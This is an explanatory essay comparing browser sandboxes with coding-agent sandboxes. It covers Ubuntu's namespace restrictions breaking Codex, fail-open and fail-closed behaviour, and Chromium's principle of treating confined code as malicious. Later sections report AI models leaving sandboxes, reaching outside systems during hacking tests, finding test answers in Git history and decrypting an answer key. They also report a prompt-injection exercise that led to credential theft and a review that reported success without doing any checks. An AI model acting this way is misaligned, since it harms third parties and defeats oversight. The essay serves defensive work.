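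Some of these exceptions expire. Another Edge policy let administrators turn off a check that keeps unknown code out of renderers, but it stopped working after version 118, according to Microsoft's *Enable renderer code integrity (obsolete)*. Chromium's developers kept an emergency switch while they retired the corresponding Chrome policy, in case the change caused serious problems. An expiry date gives the makers of incompatible software a reason to fix it, but a user's rule that lets a coding agent run Docker outside the sandbox can last indefinitely.

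### How Ubuntu broke Codex's sandbox

OpenAI moved much faster when it switched Codex's Linux sandbox from Landlock to Bubblewrap. It added Bubblewrap as an optional feature on 4 February 2026 and made it the default on 11 March. The change reached users in version 0.115.0. On some Ubuntu computers, the copy of Bubblewrap that came with Codex couldn't set up a sandbox.

The cause was a security measure in Ubuntu that restricts user namespaces. These namespaces help programs build sandboxes, but they also give ordinary programs access to kernel code normally reserved for the superuser. *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed them. Ubuntu therefore began restricting them through AppArmor, a Linux system that sets rules for individual programs. Ubuntu planned to let users try the restriction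 before turning it on by default, and it wrote exceptions for programs it expected to break.

Ubuntu exempts programs from its restrictions on unprivileged user namespaces by file path. It exempted Chrome at its usual location but initially didn't exempt Bubblewrap, because a malicious program could use Bubblewrap to start itself in a new user namespace. Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications* gives the same reason for withholding exceptions from other general-purpose launchers. Ubuntu later allowed Bubblewrap at `/usr/bin/bwrap`, but this exception didn't cover the copy Codex was using, which was stored elsewhere.

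On 17 March, OpenAI's developers changed Codex to use Ubuntu's copy of Bubblewrap when it was available. This caused a new failure on older Linux systems, whose versions of Bubblewrap didn't support an option Codex used. OpenAI then made Codex use its own copy on those systems. Switching everyone back to Landlock would have avoided the problem, but would have weakened the default sandbox and broken some network and file rules.

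The developers fixed two more problems that week. Codex had failed to start a sandbox if the user's settings listed a writable folder that didn't exist on the computer, which can happen when someone shares settings between Windows and Linux. Commands could also fail if the user opened a project through a symbolic link.

Ubuntu's restriction affected browsers too. Ubuntu exempted Chromium's stable version but not the test builds that Chromium's developers ran from their own folders. A user on Ubuntu 24.04 couldn't open ungoogled-chromium, a modified version of the browser, and got the error "No usable sandbox!"

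The easiest remedy Chromium's developers suggest is to turn off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole computer, but they warn that this disables a useful security feature. Their other suggestions are to exempt the folder that contains the test build or to use the old setuid helper. OpenAI recommends installing the system's own Bubblewrap package, but it also gives the command for turning off the restriction. Running that command lets Codex's sandbox work, but it also makes the kernel easier for every other program to attack.

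### A compiler that needed two numbers

Codex's macOS profile also blocked a programming tool from doing something apparently harmless. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, BenWibking reported that the compiler for the programming language Mojo crashed whenever Codex tried to use it. The compiler crashed because Seatbelt blocked it from getting the sizes of two of the processor's caches (small stores of fast memory) from macOS, although the crash had seemed to come from Mojo's crash-reporting tool.

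Adding two names to the profile would fix this, as adding one rule had fixed Python's semaphores. But Codex had no setting for adding them, so BenWibking published a modified version that had one. Without that version, the user had to approve each run of the compiler.

For a coding agent, compatibility risk can become security risk, because a frustrated developer may let a blocked command run outside the sandbox. The compiler needed two numbers that reveal very little, but approving a run outside the sandbox gives it all the user's rights. A browser renderer that can't read a file stays in its sandbox and displays a broken page.

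Users reported similar problems on Cursor's forum in April and May 2026. According to one thread, the sandbox couldn't start zsh, the standard shell on a Mac, under macOS 26 because the profile blocked zsh's requests for hardware details. According to another, a sandbox failed to start because of Ubuntu's namespace restriction. Other users reported searches that hung and sandbox processes that they couldn't stop. These reports don't show how common the problems were, but two closely resemble the failures in Codex.

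### Finding out what broke

Agent makers can test common tools for problems before a release, but they can't try every compiler and package script that a model might run. When OpenAI gave sandboxed Windows commands a private desktop in March 2026, a developer, iceweasel-oai, tested it with shell commands, PowerShell and a hidden copy of Notepad. Users can turn the private desktop off if a program needs the ordinary one, but Codex doesn't silently switch to the user's desktop if the private one fails.

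| | Browser maker | Agent maker |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the confined program | Rewrites its own code | Usually has to change the sandbox instead |
| Testing before release | Runs the browser's full test suite | Tests a selection of common tools |
| Measuring failures | Compares crash rates with a control group | Relies heavily on users' reports |
| Handling incompatible software | Can turn off one restriction | Often runs the whole command outside the sandbox |

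Failures are also harder to measure for an agent than for a browser. A renderer crash is nearly always a fault, so a rise in crashes during a trial is a clear warning. But commands fail all the time in programming, often because the code is wrong. A model may find another way to do the task after the sandbox blocks a command, so the user might never learn that the sandbox broke a tool.

An agent maker could count how often commands fail in the sandbox and then succeed outside it, though the count would include commands that the sandbox correctly blocked. On macOS, Codex has a command that runs a program in the sandbox and logs what Seatbelt blocks, which helps a user who already suspects that the sandbox caused a failure.

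### When the sandbox can't start

Codex, Cursor and Zed turn on their command sandboxes by default, while Claude Code's users have to turn theirs on. Codex recommends giving commands write access to projects under version control, where a developer can usually undo changes, and read-only access elsewhere.

An agent whose sandbox fails to start can refuse to run the command, ask the user, or run it without protection:

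| Program | Sandbox at first start | If the sandbox can't start |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium on Linux | On | The browser doesn't open unless the user disables the sandbox |
| Codex on Linux | On | Codex warns the user, and sandboxed commands fail |
| Cursor on Linux | On | Cursor asks the user to approve commands if the kernel is too old |
| Claude Code | Off | If the user has turned it on, Claude Code warns them and runs commands without it |

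Codex's behaviour protects the user's files, but it can produce misleading results. mountainowl's troubleshooting guide describes an automated code review that used Codex on Ubuntu. Because Bubblewrap couldn't start, Codex couldn't run the Git commands it needed to see the changes. It still reported no problems and returned a success code, so nothing alerted the developers that it hadn't examined their work.

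OpenAI later made Codex test, before running any commands, whether Bubblewrap can create a user namespace. If it can't, Codex displays a warning at start-up. On version 1 of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which doesn't support these namespaces, OpenAI made Codex reject sandboxed commands with a clear explanation. A developer at the keyboard can act on either message, but an automated job needs to treat a failed sandbox as a failed review.

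When the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code by default shows a warning and keeps working, so a user who misses the warning may think the sandbox is still limiting the agent's commands. Companies that require a sandbox can turn on `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code stop instead (Claude Code Digest, March 2026).

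## Does "assume the confined code is malicious" still work when a model chooses the commands?

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start and the harness continues without it, the safety of the user's files depends largely on the model choosing harmless commands. Chromium's developers don't rely on good behaviour, even from their own code. One design principle of their Windows sandbox is "Assume sandboxed code is malicious code".

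### Hostile from the first few calls

Chromium's developers also specify when the assumption begins. They consider the sandbox compromised, meaning it is running malicious code, once a program gets past a few early calls in `main()`, the function where it starts. In practice, they write, this could happen as soon as the program accepts its first outside input. They make no exception for code that Google has reviewed or for pages from reputable sites.

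Chromium's developers assume the confined code is malicious, so they can list everything the process could reach and ask whether the worst use of each item would be acceptable. They don't need to know the attacker's motive, recognise an attack or estimate how likely one is.

Ana can make the same kind of list for a coding agent. If Codex runs `make test` under its default policy on Linux, the command could at worst read most of her disk and ruin her project. Unless it exploited a bug, it couldn't change her tax return or contact a stranger's server. The list stays the same whether the model chose the command sensibly, misread the task or followed instructions planted by an attacker.

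The principle applies more strictly to a shell command than to a renderer. Chromium trusts a renderer briefly while it starts up, but there is no reason for a harness to trust `make test`, even for its first few calls.

Chromium's developers say the guarantee holds only if important files have correct permissions, the computer is free of malware, and other software doesn't weaken Windows' security. Even then, a hostile page can still slow the computer down, because Chromium doesn't use Windows' ability to limit a renderer's processor time and memory.

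### Where browser sandboxes fail

Attackers regularly find flaws in Chrome before Google does. Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, counts eight such flaws that attackers had exploited in 2026 by 10 November. The eighth was a memory error in the code that handles XML, a format for structured data. Google received an anonymous report of it on 6 November and released an update within four days. Google fixes many more flaws that attackers are not known to have exploited. One September update fixed 230 flaws, and attackers were known to be using one of them, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*.

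An exploited flaw isn't necessarily a sandbox escape. Poireault (2026), in *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*, describes a flaw from June that let a hostile page run an attacker's code inside the sandbox. The attacker would need a second flaw to reach the user's files. The count of eight is therefore better evidence of how often Chromium's assumption that confined code is malicious turns out to be justified than of how often its sandbox fails.

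The second flaw may be in the kernel or in a trusted process that serves the renderer. In 2025, a Project Zero researcher demonstrated an escape that used a kernel bug in Linux's code for Unix sockets, which the renderer's filter left reachable. The memory bug in Chrome's network code on Windows, described earlier, was in a trusted process.

There are also logic errors, where the program handles memory correctly but a check is missing or wrong. These include the Android flaw that let a hijacked renderer get around site isolation, and most of the browser-process flaws that Barth and colleagues counted in 2008. Assuming the renderer is malicious helps programmers find such errors, because it makes them consider what would happen if every message from it were false.

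### Where agent sandboxes have failed

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude mostly describes failures of the last two kinds. It also describes one that hardly arises for a renderer, which starts with almost no access.

| Type of fault | Browser example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the kernel | Linux's Unix socket code | None in Anthropic's account |
| Fault in a trusted process | Chrome's network code on Windows | Claude Code ran a project's settings before the user gave consent |
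| Missing or mistaken check | Chrome's network code on Android | Cowork's proxy let files go to a stranger's account at an approved address |
| No limit in the way | Rare | A pasted prompt led Claude to steal cloud credentials |

The settings fault came from trusting files because they were already on the developer's disk, even though the developer might have downloaded the project a minute earlier to review a stranger's changes. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, which applies Chromium's principle to the harness.

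Anthropic says a human contractor given the pasted prompt would have done the same as Claude. That is probably true, and it means that making the model as careful as a competent contractor wouldn't have changed the outcome.

In other cases, nobody attacked the model. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to complete a task. One model searched a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test, and another worked out which published test it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

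Anthropic found that long-tested parts such as seccomp held, while its own newer parts failed. This is useful to anyone building a harness, but it is weak evidence that the kernel is safe, because it comes from one company's incidents and an attacker has little reason to use a valuable kernel bug on an agent that will run a settings file without being asked. As harnesses improve, attackers may turn to the kernel more often. Chrome's attackers have had to look for bugs there, or in the browser process, because a renderer can reach little else.

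Strong isolation also caused an unexpected problem. A company that assumes the confined code is malicious will want to monitor it as well as isolate it, but the software companies run on employees' computers to spot intrusions couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

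### The user, the attacker and the model

Anthropic sorts the risks by source. A user may direct the agent to do harm, deliberately or carelessly, for example by telling it to bypass an annoying check. An outside attacker may plant instructions in something the agent reads, or attack the harness or proxy directly. The model may also take a harmful action that nobody wanted.

A single incident can involve all three sources. In the pasted-prompt exercise, an attacker supplied the instructions, the user entered them and the model carried them out. A defence that has to identify the source first would have worked poorly there, which is a reason to look for limits that hold against all three.

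| Limit | User | Outside attacker | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Weak if the request looks legitimate | Strong against one attempt, weaker against many | Already failed, by definition |
| The user's approval | None, since the user wants the action | Weak if the request looks routine | Weak once the user stops reading |
| An automated reviewer | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A sandbox that the user can lift | Weak | Holds until someone approves an exception | Holds until someone approves an exception |
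| A sandbox that nobody in the session can lift | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Holds against copying | Holds against copying | Holds against copying |

Only the last two rows hold in every column, and even those hold only if the sandbox has no bugs or wrong settings. The last row covers only copying a credential, because a command may still be able to use it through a proxy.

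The other defences perform well but still fail some of the time. In a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The version of the automated reviewer that Anthropic described in May blocked only about 0.4% of harmless commands but missed about 17% of actions in which the model overstepped its task.

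Such numbers matter less for accidents, because nobody repeats an accident on purpose. An attacker who can plant text in many projects needs to succeed only once, so Chromium's developers want guarantees about what code can do rather than a low rate of bad behaviour.

Cowork's first design shows how to apply the principle to an agent. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operated outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if Claude gained superuser rights inside the machine. Anthropic relied mostly on these two and deliberately kept the other four minimal. Cowork also lets a user share a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them, which limits the damage it can do where it has to work.

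### Searching for a gap

An attack on a renderer is usually finished code written to exploit a particular flaw, but a model can look for a gap while it works and try something else when its first idea fails. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down.

Models are also getting better at finding software flaws generally. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Browser makers benefit too. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix bugs in Firefox, and Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results.

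On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. The partner's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case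 as serious.

In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

These cases show that a model can find and use a way out when its task gives it a reason to. We can't infer from them how often an ordinary coding agent would do anything similar, because these models were told to attack something and the testers had switched off Claude's usual safeguards against hacking.

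OpenAI's models defeated a boundary, whereas Claude mostly used connections that people had left open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no case of a model breaking the boundary of the company's own sandbox tools, but it does report models exploiting wrong settings. A mistake in a settings file may therefore be a more immediate danger to Ana than a new kernel bug, because she is more likely to make the mistake than Claude is to find the bug.

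### Asking for more access

Unlike a renderer, a model can support a request for more access with a reason in fluent English. The reason may be honest, mistaken or written by an attacker.

Chromium's principle suggests ignoring the reason for a request and judging it by the worst thing the extra access would permit. If Claude wants to run a script outside the sandbox to download one package, Ana would have to ask whether she could accept that script reading her SSH key and sending it away. She couldn't accept the worst case for most requests of this kind, but she may well accept it for a request to contact one package registry from inside the sandbox.

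Few harnesses could apply this rule strictly today. They usually make exceptions by running the whole command outside the sandbox, and refusing every request to do so would block a lot of ordinary work.

### Leaving something for others to run

A sandboxed command may write to the project, and people and programs outside the sandbox will later run what it wrote. Suppose Claude follows instructions planted in a web page and adds harmful code to one of Ana's tests. The sandbox limits the damage when Claude runs the test, but when Ana runs it from her own terminal the next morning, the code has all of Ana's permissions. Her colleagues or a company server that tests every change may run it too.

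Agent makers protect the files most likely to cause this, such as Git's hooks, but they can't protect source code and build scripts from an agent whose job is to edit them. Renderers don't really have this problem, because Chromium doesn't let them write to the disk. The closest case is a program the user downloads and chooses to open.

Files can also carry instructions into an agent's later sessions. Claude Code reads standing instructions from CLAUDE.md when it starts, and scheduled agents keep notes between sessions. If an injection gets into any of these, the agent reads it again each time it starts. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents keep more material between sessions.

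Anthropic's staff encountered a minor case of this after the pasted-prompt exercise. They shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat service, to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

A similar risk arises between agents. A harness may send a helper agent to read an untrusted page and report the facts, which keeps the page's raw text away from the main agent. If the main agent trusts the report because it came from the helper, an attacker who manipulates the helper through the page can get false claims or instructions trusted as well.

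Assuming the code is malicious still works, but the assumption has to extend to the command's output. Ana would have to treat the project as untrusted after each session, and either review the changes before running them or run them in a sandbox. An operating system can't enforce this, because any program she starts in the ordinary way runs with her permissions.

### Tests in weakened sandboxes

Anthropic has measured how often its models use a gap in a sandbox when they find one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help the model finish.

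杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the test has 26 flawed sandboxes, built from Linux namespaces, containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some instructions add urgency or tell the model to search for something, but none tells or permits it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the whole test, and the models run without the safeguards that Anthropic's products add.

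The test separates reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without justification. The last two give these results:

| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Used outside resources without justification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The first column comes from Pogorelec and the second from 杨, who also gives 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement within a few months. Anthropic isn't sure why it happened, but suspects that training on examples with explicit boundaries helped.

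The newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but mostly stopped there. This rate matters to sandbox designers because it shows how often a model will discover a gap. Whether the model then goes further depends on its training and on who is influencing it.

When Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and what its limits were, and instructed them to stop and report if they lacked permission, they reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. For the 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic also tried giving the models a tool for reporting sandbox flaws and having the automated reviewer check their commands. With all three measures, five of the six models never used an outside resource without justification, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of cases.

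Those impressive results come from models that nobody was trying to hijack. An attacker's text could tell the model to ignore the instructions that worked so well. Mythos 5.2 also more often wrote that it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company doesn't treat the percentages as real-world rates, or the three measures as a substitute for configuring and patching the sandbox properly.

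### If most harm is accidental

One objection is that agents seldom face an attacker and mostly do harm by accident, so modest limits would be enough. Some evidence supports this. In the four incidents from the hacking tests, Anthropic found that Claude kept to its assigned exercise throughout, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done. The company considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. Plain instructions also worked in the sandbox tests, which suggests that many models overstep because nobody has told them the limits.

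But accidents can defeat modest limits too, as Wiesen recognised when he gave up the advisory network block in Codex's first Windows sandbox. A limit has to work on programs that weren't written to follow it, and a kernel-enforced limit does, whether or not the program is hostile.

At the kernel level, a model that persists with its task can also resemble an attacker. It may try another route after being denied access, or use a password it happens to find. Anthropic lists "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal among the problems behind the incidents. Neither requires malice, though that would probably not matter to the owner of the affected system.

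The reply is more persuasive about how much protection to use. A command that goes wrong by accident is very unlikely to exploit a kernel bug, so Ana risks little by letting her agent make most system calls while it works on her own code. She has more reason to worry about a stranger's project with hundreds of unfamiliar packages, any of which could contain a deliberate attack. For that work, a virtual machine with its own kernel is worth the trouble, even if the model behaves perfectly.
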